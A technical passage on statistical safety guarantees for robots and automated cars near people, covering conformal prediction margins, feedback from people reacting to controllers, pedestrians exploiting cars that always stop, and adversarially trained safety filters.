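The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. Exchangeability fails if the calibration data come from summer and the car drives in winter. It also fails for successive moments in one encounter, since each depends on the one before.

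If the required position is greater than K, no recorded error is large enough and the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least (1 − δ)/δ calibration errors. The table compares this minimum with the number of failure-free trials needed for a 95% upper bound.

| Failure probability | Minimum calibration errors | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 60 |
| 1% | 99 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3,000 |
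| 10^-8 | 100 million | 300 million |

The minimum gives a weak guarantee, because the stated probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and the true coverage with a particular set may be higher or lower. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) illustrates this for a nominal coverage of 90%. The distribution given by Lindemann and colleagues implies that the true coverage usually lies between about 84% and 95% with 100 calibration errors, and between 88% and 92% with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 for most purposes. An engineer who needs assurance about one particular set can use a higher position in the ranking. For example, aiming for 94.8% coverage with 1,000 errors is enough to be 99% sure of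 at least 90%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across people. At the crossing, a 95% bound could cover every attentive pedestrian but only 75% of the distracted ones. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each situation is impossible without further assumptions.

### Conformal risk control in a barrier filter

A large error in predicting someone's position may not matter if they are walking away from the robot. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the error in the barrier condition itself. Let B be the value of dh/dt + α(h) with the person's actual action, minus a small allowance for the time between control updates. Let B̂ be the same quantity with the predicted action. The filter requires B̂ to be at least a safety margin λ. If B̂ differs from B by no more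 than λ, then B is non-negative and the real system meets the barrier condition.

Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, limits an average loss instead of a failure probability. The loss is the amount by which the error exceeds the margin λ, max(0, |B − B̂| − λ). The method picks the smallest λ that keeps the average loss below a target r, with a correction for the limited sample. Because moments in one encounter are not exchangeable, the method gives later time steps more weight. The guarantee then contains an extra term for the remaining dependence. This term is difficult to compute, but Gonzales and colleagues expect it to be small.

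A small average loss can still include a few large errors. If the permitted average loss is r, Markov's inequality implies that, ignoring the extra term, the error exceeds λ + r/q with probability at most q. With r = 0.01 and q = 1%, the additional margin r/q is 1, a hundred times the permitted average loss.

Gonzales and colleagues trained a small network to choose λ from the current situation. They tested it in simulated crowds, using a model trained on real recordings to generate the pedestrians. They ran each filter 500 times.

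| Filter | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin adapted to the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

With the adaptive margin, the robot was much safer and still reached its goal most of the time. It missed the 99% safety target, however, and Gonzales and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors in the network that chooses λ. Even a filter that met the target could have many unsafe runs, because the theorem covers only one time step. Runs in another test, with a single person, lasted 80 steps. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being safe, 55% of those runs would contain a violation.

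The calibration data also came from simulated people. The margin therefore covers random variation within the pedestrian model, but not the difference between that model and real pedestrians. The recordings used to build the model contained no robots, and according to the study, both conformal filters will perform worse if behaviour during deployment differs from the data.

### When outside conditions change

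Changes in weather, traffic density or local habits can make old calibration data unrepresentative. If the engineer knows how much these changes can increase prediction errors, they can restore the guarantee by increasing the error bound C. For example, if rain increases any braking-prediction error by at most 0.5 m/s², adding 0.5 m/s² to C is enough. If instead up to 3% of drivers are of a new kind who might behave in any way, the engineer can keep 95% coverage by aiming for 98% on the old data.

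A single bound for every possible change would be very cautious. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) obtain a less cautious bound by using a condition that the robot can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for any value of this condition. In use, the robot observes the current value, generates matching calibration errors and calculates C from them. It then adds a correction for the difference between the generated errors and real ones. Each error is scaled by the typical error for that agent and time step, and the score for a run is its largest scaled error, so the guarantee covers the whole run instead of a single step.

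The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, which drifted sideways by increasing amounts across ten environments. The generative model was trained on five of these. The corrected bounds met the 90% coverage target in all ten, with almost perfect safety. With fixed calibration data, violations were frequent when the robot planned its route only once. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even when the bounds were wrong, so a low collision rate is poor evidence that the bounds are right.

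The method needs an estimate of how far the generated errors are from reality. Rahaman and colleagues obtain it from a few trajectories recorded under the new conditions or, if there are none, from data recorded under the most similar conditions. An entirely new kind of behaviour would make both estimates unreliable. Speed may also be a problem, because each planning step took up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors, while the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the robot itself to future work.

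### Rules and independent safeguards

Cheng, Murray and Burdick conclude that engineers should stop treating human behaviour purely as a random process. People follow rules, and an engineer can write these into the model as a contract. For example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. Learned models still predict what people will probably do, while the contract limits which behaviour the certificate has to cover. Like an action bound, the contract allows a proof that covers everyone who keeps to it, without having to estimate extremely small probabilities.

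Someone still has to measure how often people break the contract, and the 3/n rule applies to that rate too. Independent safeguards reduce the testing needed. Suppose people break the contract in one case in 10,000, and an emergency system fails to prevent harm in one in 10,000 of those cases. The combined rate is 10^-8, but supporting each figure separately at 95% confidence takes only 30,000 trials without a failure.

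The multiplication is valid only if the second figure comes from cases in which someone has broken the contract. Cheng, Murray and Burdick accept that different sensors may fail independently, but not that different predictions of the same person do. Two predictors trained on similar traffic will probably miss the same sudden swerve. If the second misses a tenth of the swerves that the first misses, the combined rate is 10^-5. A safeguard that does not predict people, such as a lower speed or a longer gap, avoids this shared weakness. Engineers can also test it as often as they like against violations staged on a track, instead of waiting for real drivers to commit them.

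## When people change their behaviour because of the controller

A response shift is a change in people's behaviour caused by the controller itself. Papers also call it an endogenous or policy-induced distribution shift. An error bound describes how people behaved around an earlier controller. Installing a certificate that uses the bound changes the controller, and people react to the change, so the bound may no longer hold. Engineers can record people's behaviour again to get a new bound, but using it changes the controller again. Any update can cause a response shift, and engineers cannot record the new behaviour before installing the update.

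### A margin that changes the error it has to cover

Suppose an automated car predicts the paths of pedestrians and keeps an extra margin m from each predicted path. Under the old controller, which had no margin, 95% of the prediction errors were below 0.6 m. But a car that passes further away leaves pedestrians more freedom. Some wait at the kerb and others step into the road, so the predictions get worse. Suppose the error to be covered is

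0.6 + 0.5m metres.

The engineer sets the margin m to 0.6 m from the old data, but the error under the new controller is 0.9 m. If every error has grown by 0.3 m, the margin covers only pedestrians whose error used to be below 0.3 m. With normally distributed errors, that is about 67% of pedestrians instead of 95%.

Recording more encounters with the old controller would not help, because it would only give the engineer a more precise estimate of the 0.6 m. Conformal prediction requires the new errors to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and they are not, because they tend to rank among the largest however many old errors the engineer has.

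The obvious remedy is to record people again under the new controller and update the margin. The table shows the result for the slope of 0.5 and a stronger response with a slope of 1.1.

| Update | Margin with slope 0.5 | Margin with slope 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 | 0.90 m | 1.26 m |
| 3 | 1.05 m | 1.99 m |
| 4 | 1.13 m | 2.78 m |
| 10 | 1.20 m | 9.56 m |

With a slope of 0.5, the margin settles at 1.2 m, where it equals the error it produces. Each earlier margin is smaller than the error it causes. With a slope above 1, each extra metre of margin adds more than a metre of error, so the margin grows without limit. No margin is large enough, so the car would have to stop passing pedestrians or use a different kind of controller.

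An engineer who knew the slope could calculate the 1.2 m directly. But the old data all come from a controller with no margin, so they contain no information about the slope.

### Allowing for the shift before each update

Two papers from November 2025 deal with this loop in different ways. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, limit how far behaviour can shift in one update and include that shift in the next margin. They use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which gives error bounds that still hold if an opponent alters each new case by a limited amount. Here the change of controller takes the place of the opponent. The method works as follows:

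1. Start with a margin m large enough to be safe under the first controller.
2. Run the controller many times and calculate q, the error bound for people's present behaviour.
3. Choose the smallest next margin m′ that satisfies m′ ≥ q + κ|m′ − m|.
4. Plan again with m′. If a safe plan exists, install it and return to step 2.

The gain κ limits how strongly people respond. It is the product of two sensitivities: how much the car's plan changes when the margin changes, and how far people's paths move when the plan changes. With κ = 0.5, changing the margin by 1 m can change a prediction error by at most 0.5 m. The solution in step 3 is

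m′ = (q + κm)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ m, and m′ = (q − κm)/(1 − κ) if q > m.

In the pedestrian example, the margin starts at 3 m. The error bound is 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 m, so the next margin is (2.1 + 1.5)/1.5 = 2.4 m. At that margin, the error is only 1.8 m. The next two margins are 2.0 m and 1.73 m, and later ones keep shrinking towards 1.2 m but are never too small.

The extra caution matters more when people move unpredictably in response to a closer car. Suppose the error is 1.8 − 0.5m, which also settles at 1.2 m. At a margin of 3 m, the measured error is only 0.3 m. An engineer who adopted 0.3 m as the new margin would face an error of 1.65 m. The formula instead gives a margin of 1.2 m, which exactly covers the error at that margin.

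The formula requires κ < 1, because otherwise increasing a margin that is too small can raise the error at least as fast as the margin grows. The proof that the margins converge needs the stricter condition κ < 1/3, because each update can multiply the distance from the final margin by up to 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only when κ < 1/3. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the pedestrian example converges with κ = 0.5.

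The guarantee applies to each update separately. In the experiments, it allowed a 5% chance at each update that the calibration data would be misleading. Otherwise, the next plan was safe with a probability of at least 90%. Over 20 updates, those allowances add up to 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee that all 20 margins are valid.

Finding κ for real people is the main difficulty. A bound calculated from the dynamics grows exponentially with the length of the plan and soon becomes too conservative to use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating κ from the steepest change seen across a range of margins, which requires testing those margins on people. The theory also assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in a person's path. This assumption can fail when a pedestrian is deciding whether to cross, because they may walk instead of waiting if the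 car is slightly slower.

### Tests with a simulated pedestrian and quadcopters

In their first test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moved away from it. The predictor deliberately ignored this reaction. Each update used 1,000 runs, and the target was to cover the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of them. The margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 in the simulation's distance units, and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

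When recalibration left out the allowance for response shift, coverage fell to almost zero in the early updates and recovered only once the margin had settled. This fits the second version of the pedestrian example, in which the car first kept far away and the pedestrian hardly reacted, so the measured errors were misleadingly small. Two methods that calibrated only once kept a margin of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to almost zero.

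The second test used a quadcopter flying among five others. A safety filter with a barrier function kept it outside a margin around each of the others' predicted positions. The first margin was 8 m and the measured error bound was 1.31 m. With κ = 0.6, the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, and after five updates it was 1.02 m. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The convergence theorem did not apply because κ was well above 1/3, but the margin still settled.

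This test provides little evidence about safety around people who respond strongly. No collisions occurred with any of the methods, including those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions together and barely changed their behaviour.

### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly without a separate allowance for the shift. They start with a controller that has no margin for prediction errors, record how the other vehicles behave, calculate an error bound and install it. To avoid large jumps, they mix the old margin with the new bound:

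new margin = (1 − w) × old margin + w × new error bound,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. The loop stops when the margin hardly changes.

Their convergence condition is that the product of two sensitivities, L_MPC × L_CP, is less than 1. L_MPC limits how much everyone's movements change when the margin changes, and L_CP limits how much the error bound changes when the movements change. They argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, so the condition mainly restricts how strongly the vehicles respond. If the condition holds, repeated updates lead to the same stable pattern of behaviour from any starting point.

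Mixing old and new margins can stop an oscillation, but it does not help when the error bound grows by more than a metre for each metre of added margin. If the error bound changes by s metres per metre of margin, and the new margin has weight w in the mix, the effective slope is 1 − w + ws. With s = −1.5 and w = 0.5, the slope is −0.25 and the margin settles. If s is above 1, the slope is also above 1 for any positive w, so the margin does not settle.

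Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that had to cross paths. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used a margin, and the target was for at most 15% of the other vehicle's positions to fall outside the predicted regions. The table gives the results after each round, from 200 test runs.

| Round | Runs with a collision | Positions outside the predicted region |
|---|---|---|
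| 0 (no margin) | 42.5% | – |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 12.4% |

After four rounds, the vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 96.5% of runs, compared with 90.5% for a vehicle calibrated once with the same total amount of data. The one-time calibration was too cautious and sometimes left both vehicles waiting for each other. Also retraining the predictor in every round raised the success rate to 97.0%.

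With three vehicles all using margins, one-time calibration had the opposite fault, leaving 40.4% of positions outside the predicted regions against a target of 10%. Four rounds of recalibration reduced this to 11.0%, or 7.1% with a retrained predictor. But when Binny and Dixit continued recalibrating without retraining the predictor, the margins started to change again. They conclude that the margins had settled at an unstable point, so an engineer who stops when two successive margins agree may stop too early.

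The safety guarantee applies only at the stable point. In round 0, 42.5% of runs had a collision, and round 2 missed its coverage target, so nobody should run this procedure around people unless another safeguard prevents collisions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes methods that guarantee coverage after each update from methods that guarantee only convergence. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) covers the case where updating stops slightly short of the stable point, in which the loss of coverage is at most roughly proportional to the remaining distance times people's sensitivity to the predictor.

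Neither of the November 2025 studies involved real people. An equation determined the pedestrian's behaviour, and the quadcopters and vehicles used programmed or learned controllers. The experiments therefore show that the methods can handle response shift, but not how strongly people respond.

### A stable point need not be a good one

The general theory behind these methods is performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the behaviour it causes produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the behaviour it causes.

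Retraining can settle on a forecast that doesn't have the lowest error, as a biased coin shows. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θX. The forecast affects the coin, so the true probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. Retraining settles where the two probabilities are equal, at θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, so θ = 0.25. The average squared error there is 0.1875. At θ = 0.33 the error is only 0.1833, even though the forecasts are further from 0.5 than the true probabilities. The more extreme forecasts make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

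When a controller operates around people, the stable point is where its error bound is valid. The lowest prediction error may instead come from making people more predictable. A stable point can still be bad for people. For example, if pedestrians stop using a crossing because the cars frighten them, their behaviour is stable and easy to predict.

Retraining converges if εβ/γ < 1, where ε bounds how much behaviour shifts when the model changes, β bounds how quickly the gradient of the loss changes, and γ is the least curvature of the loss. Like the slope in the margin example, the ratio εβ/γ bounds how much of a change in the model remains after one round of retraining. Under related conditions, every stable model lies close to every optimal one, and the bound on the distance between them shrinks as people respond less.

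The condition fails when people make all-or-nothing decisions. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast probability of congestion is at least 50% and use it otherwise. The road then empties when congestion is forecast and fills when it isn't, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. Perdomo and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that a stable model may not exist.

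Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that such thresholds are common. For example, doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally hard. However, there is always a random mixture of models that is stable on average, and the paper gives an efficient way to find one if the loss is convex. On the congested road, choosing between forecasts of 49.9% and 50% by coin toss would fill the road half the time, which closely matches both forecasts.

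This approach is less useful for safety certificates. The mixture is stable only on average, so an individual controller in it may have too small a margin for the behaviour it causes. The number of deployments needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights. The loss for such a network is generally not convex either.

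### People who remember earlier controllers

So far, people's behaviour has depended only on the current controller. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) also lets it depend on how they behaved before. For instance, people may hear late about a change to the controller, or may have formed habits around an older version.

Memory makes convergence harder. In one of the paper's examples, it lowers the permitted sensitivity from 1 to 1/2. The pedestrian example shows why. Suppose the next error, in metres, is 0.6 + 0.5m plus half the previous error, where m is the margin. The engineer sets m equal to the previous error, so the next error is 0.6 + m. The margin then grows by 0.6 metres at every update, although the response to the margin alone still has a slope of 0.5.

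Slow reactions can also make a new calibration misleading. If only half the pedestrians have adjusted to the 0.6 m margin, the recorded errors understate the shift to come. Brown and colleagues analyse a retraining method that keeps the same model until behaviour has almost settled. In a setting where groups react at different speeds, this method needs a similar number of deployments but less retraining. Waiting gives better data for a safety certificate, but the car needs a margin that is safe in the meantime.

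### When the response changes the dynamics

Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, apply the same idea to controllers. The state follows

next x = (A + Δ_t)x + Bu + noise,

where A and B are fixed matrices and Δ_t is a random change in the dynamics at step t. Its distribution depends on the controller. A stable controller is one that has the lowest expected cost under the dynamics it causes. They prove that exactly one exists if

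Σ_t ε_t × (ν_{t+1} + … + ν_T) < μ.

Here ε_t measures how strongly a change of controller affects the dynamics at step t, the weights ν measure the effect on costs at later steps, and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the total cost. An early response carries more weight because it affects every later step.

If the system tends to settle by itself, the condition only requires the sum of the ε_t to be small enough. In an unstable system, disturbances grow, so the permitted response at an early step shrinks exponentially with the time remaining. If disturbances grow by 10% per step over 60 steps, the limit on ε_t is about 3,000 times lower at the first step than at the last.

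Cai and colleagues also give a gradient method for finding the stable controller. The method's expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of updates. They tested it on a simulated investor whose trades influenced the prices of ten stocks over 60 days. With stable dynamics, the method converged whether the market's strongest responses came early, late or in random order, but with unstable dynamics it converged only when they came late.

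For traffic, this suggests that people's reactions matter most when the controller has little natural stability and a long time remaining. But the theorem concerns cost and includes no forbidden region, so a stable controller of this kind still needs a safety certificate that covers the dynamics the controller causes.

### Controllers that influence people deliberately

An engineer can also make use of people's responses. Pandya and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation with a method they call SLIDE. The arm reaches for an object when it predicts that the human will respond by choosing another, but it is allowed to do this only while it has a safe way to back off.

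Training limits the human's actions to movements that are sufficiently likely given the robot's plan. The robot's state includes its current beliefs about the human, so the robot can become more cautious if the human does not react as expected. The whole state has 39 variables.

Predicting the human's actions from the robot's plan narrows the bound on those actions. On average, the bound covered about 8 units of the 20 physically possible, compared with 12.5 when the predictor ignored the plan. The robot finished in 1.9 seconds instead of 2.5, but its collision rate was 1.9% instead of 1.5%. When the human was changing goals, however, the bounds were almost the same size, at 12.8 with the plan and 13.7 without it.

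Pandya and colleagues also tested the robot with two kinds of human that the predictor had never seen, using 1,000 trials each.

| Simulated human | Collisions | Robot reached a goal | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, avoids the robot's type of object | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| Stubborn, never changes goal | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| Adversarial, heads for the object the robot seems to want | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

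The stubborn human made almost no difference, because the action bound still included most of what this human did. In one run, the robot tried to make the human switch, then chose another object itself. The adversarial human doubled the collision rate by taking actions the predictor had learned to treat as unlikely. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to a robot trained against every possible action when the predictions are unreliable. They also say the learned value function still needs verification. No real people took part in the experiments.

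### Is steering people acceptable?

People influence one another all the time. Pandya and colleagues mention drivers who nudge into a lane and people who grab their favourite bottle first. A robot that moves among people cannot avoid influencing them, so the question is which kinds of influence a safety certificate may depend on.

Suppose an automated car edges forward at a crossing so that pedestrians wait. Their paths become easier to predict, so the measured errors fall and the next calibration allows a smaller safety margin. The certificate may be statistically valid for the people who now wait, but a child who does not understand the car's signal, or a blind pedestrian who cannot see it, may still walk into the road. The pedestrians who wait also lose time, which the certificate does not take into account.

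The safety guarantee should therefore hold for people who do not yield. Influencing people can then make the robot faster without endangering anyone who ignores it. SLIDE's results with the stubborn human suggest that this need not slow the robot much, at least in simulation. The engineer can test the guarantee by calibrating and running the controller with people who ignore it, and can widen the action bound if the failure rate rises.

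A robot that always gets its target object may be safe but still unfair. Signals that give people useful information, such as a car slowing down early to show that it will stop, are easier to justify than movements that work by frightening people. Both make people more predictable, so prediction error cannot distinguish between them. The designer has to measure separately how long people wait, how often they give way and whether they stop using the crossing.

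## When people exploit or attack the controller

Some people work out what a controller will do and use this to their advantage. A pedestrian may step in front of an automated car because it will stop. A rival may choose the most dangerous actions the action bound allows. An attacker may break an assumption behind the proof, such as that the sensor readings are correct. A worst-case certificate still holds against the pedestrian and the rival, though the machine may become too slow to be useful. It does not hold against the attacker unless the designer has allowed for false information.

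### The game of chicken at a crossing

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, treats a crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken. Each side wants to go first, and both lose badly if neither gives way. The pedestrian weighs the time saved by crossing at once against the risk of injury or death. Invented payoffs show how the argument works:

| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
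|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian +1, car −1 | Pedestrian −10,000, car −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Both 0 | Pedestrian −1, car +1 |

This game has two stable outcomes, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

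Suppose the car keeps going if the pedestrian waits, and fails to stop with probability q if the pedestrian steps out. Waiting is worth −1. Stepping out is worth (1 − q) − 10,000q on average, which is better than −1 when q is below about 1 in 5,000. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 1,000 because they are drunk or distracted, stepping out is worth about −9 and the pedestrian waits. If an automated car fails to stop one time in a million, stepping out is worth about +0.99 and the pedestrian steps out.

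In Millard-Ball's own model, the pedestrian likewise yielded to a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*. A good safety certificate makes q smaller, which strengthens the pedestrian's incentive to step out.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, his summary of the paper, Millard-Ball (2016) notes that the argument holds only if the car has enough distance to brake. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are automated. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, they may stay cautious while automated and human-driven cars share the road because they can't be sure which is which. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures Millard-Ball considers: pedestrians may take over city centres, cities may hold them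 back with fences and fines, or people may keep driving themselves because it is faster.

### How people treat automated cars

The argument that people will exploit the controller is stronger than the evidence that they do. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a physical vehicle. The pedestrians' behavior could be explained by a model called Sequential Chicken, in which both sides repeatedly choose whether to give way as they approach each other. This supports the use of game theory, but it does not show that people take advantage of automated cars more than they do of human drivers.

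People may also fail to choose the best action for themselves. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* describes a study that linked a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator for 32 pairs of people. Their behaviour varied widely and did not match the Nash equilibrium, the outcome that standard game theory predicts for fully rational players. A certificate therefore should not assume that pedestrians will step out only when it benefits them.

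In *Running into Traffic*, Al-Taie, Goodge and colleagues (2026), from Glasgow and the South Korean university KAIST, studied runners, who lose more by stopping than walkers do. Outdoors, 24 people wearing augmented-reality headsets each crossed a virtual road six times walking and six times running. A virtual automated car approached at 48 km/h and either yielded or did not. In some trials, lights on the car signalled whether it would yield.

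The participants stopped 163 times while walking and 63 times while running. Three crossings by runners ended in a collision, all with a car that did not yield. In one case, the car had no lights and the runner misjudged it. In the other two, the runners knew from the car's red lights that it would not stop, and they sped up to get across first. One explained, "I risked it to quickly cross before the car reached".

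These collisions show that people can use a safety signal to take a risk the designer did not intend. They are not exploitation, which requires a car that gives way. The participants may have been bolder than they would be on a road, because the virtual car could not hurt anyone.

Direct reports of exploitation are mostly anecdotes, which can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the right of way. "I know that automatic car is gonna stop," she says. Other residents quoted in the article think the cars have become more aggressive.

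Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, who is quoted in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). He says the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. Ludwick's stated reason is disruption in general, so the change is only indirect evidence that people were taking advantage of the cars.

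### Training against a learned adversary

A rival who wants to cause trouble can do more than step out at a convenient moment. To prepare for such opponents, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train a controller against a second network that tries to make it fail. This adversary picks a disturbance d within a fixed bound. In the paper, d stands for modelling errors and outside forces, but it could equally be a human action within an action bound. Training repeats these steps:

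1. Choose a starting state and an adversary from a list of the strongest so far, and simulate a run.
2. Adjust a value network Q(x, u, d) towards (1 − γ)l(x′) + γ min{l(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′)}. This is the discounted safety Bellman equation, with actions for both players.
3. Adjust the current adversary to lower Q and, less often, the controller to raise it.
4. From time to time, play the saved controllers against the saved adversaries and drop the weakest of each.

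The adversary learns faster so it can find the current controller's weaknesses. The list of past adversaries keeps the controller from specialising against a single opponent.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough that they could compute the true worst case on a grid of 91 million points. The learned value function wrongly labelled states as safe at a rate of 1.4%, and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. Against the true worst-case disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states where the best controller would have survived. A simulated run against the learned adversary looked safe for 12% of the states where the learned controller failed in the true worst case.

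As in Bajcsy and Fisac's filter, a weak fallback controller costs only extra interventions, but a weak adversary can make the filter approve an action that leads to a crash. Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned controller as the fallback but replace the learned adversary with a calculation that covers every disturbance within the bound. They compared this filter with two simpler ones:

| How the filter checks an action | Runs without a failure |
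|---|---|
| Sign of the learned value | 94% |
| Simulated run against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Every disturbance within the bound, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

All the runs began in states from which the learned controller could stay safe, so the 100% does not mean the filter can keep the car safe from every starting state. Adding a small safety threshold also raised the first filter to 100%, but engineers would have to tune the threshold by hand. Only the last filter comes with a proof, which covers the filter's lookahead period. The proof extends to all later time if the fallback always brings the car into a set where it can provably stay.

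Later work makes the training more reliable and the filter smoother. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a version of the training converges locally, which means the adversary it finds may be the strongest only among similar ones. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the sudden switch to a fallback with the smallest sufficient correction. With u_p as the proposed action, their filter solves

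minimise |u − u_p|² subject to min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V_s(x)),

where β(r) is an increasing function that is zero at r = 0 and never exceeds r. It sets how much of the safety value must survive the next step. If Q and V_s are exact, a permitted input always exists in the safe set, because the best fallback action keeps the worst-case Q at V_s(x). The filter needs no equations of motion, since Q already takes the action and the disturbance as inputs. A trained adversary supplies the minimising d, because searching for it at every step would take too long.

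Oh and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, while the adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed up in all 50 trials, compared with 38% of trials with a filter that switches to a fallback and 16% with no filter. With the switching filter, the robot also alternated so often between walking and recovering that it made little progress.

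Fifty trials without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 6%. The test also used the same adversary that the new filter used to choose its actions, so the filter could predict each push. A different adversary might expose weaknesses that this one did not.

A human opponent can also manipulate what the robot learns. Suppose a driver slows down several times to let an automated car merge, and the car narrows the range of driver actions it guards against because the driver seems cooperative. The driver can then speed up once the car has committed to a merge. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the robot's learning process in the dynamics, so the adversary can choose actions to influence the robot's beliefs as well as its position. The robot can still benefit from learning about people, but the safety analysis allows for them misleading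 it.

### When the worst case leaves no room

Consider a car passing a person who stands a distance y from its path and can move towards it at a speed of up to w. The person reaches the path after y/w seconds. If the person starts moving when the car is a distance d away, a car at speed v can avoid hitting them in two ways. It can stop in time if d ≥ v²/(2b), or it can get there first if d ≤ vy/w. At a steady speed, one of these always works only if

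v ≤ 2by/w.

The table gives this limit for b = 6 m/s², using the average crossing speeds that Al-Taie and colleagues recorded, 1.75 m/s for walkers and 2.62 m/s for runners.

| Distance from the car's path | Limit if people may walk out | Limit if people may run out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 74 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 1 m | 25 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 0.5 m | 12 km/h | 8 km/h |

A real bound would have to use top speeds and a reaction time, which would lower every figure. The limit falls to zero for someone at the edge of the path, so the car could not pass that person.

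A better network or verifier cannot remove this drawback, because the calculation is already exact for the assumed behaviour. The designer can only move the car further from people, improve its brakes or assume less dangerous behaviour. The racing filter in *Safety with Agency* does not model rival drivers as adversaries, which avoids the drawback but gives up the protection.

### A valid certificate and a failing service

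Passengers' trips take longer when pedestrians exploit a car that always stops for them. Suppose a route is 2 km long with 20 crossings, and the car could drive it in 200 seconds at 10 m/s. Each stop adds about 9 seconds if the car brakes at 3 m/s², waits 5 seconds and accelerates at 2 m/s². If someone steps out at one crossing in ten, the trip takes 218 seconds on average. If people learn that the car always stops and step out at eight crossings in ten, the average rises to 347 seconds. The certificate is equally valid in both cases, because every pedestrian stays within the action bound and the car never hits anyone, but the proof doesn't limit how long the trip takes.

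An operator losing passengers to human taxi drivers has a reason to relax the bound. Suppose it wants its cars to drive at 30 km/h past people 0.5 m from their path. By the formula above, it would have to assume that nobody enters the road faster than 0.72 m/s, less than half the average walking speed in the study. The new certificate would pass every check, but a person who stepped out at normal walking speed could be hit at up to 6.4 m/s (23 km/h), even if the car braked fully at once.

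This would be most dangerous around people who used to step out in front of the old car to make it slow down. They have learned to rely on the car stopping, and many would keep doing this until they noticed the change. Data collected before they formed this habit would understate how often people exceed the new bound, so the operator would have to measure that rate again.

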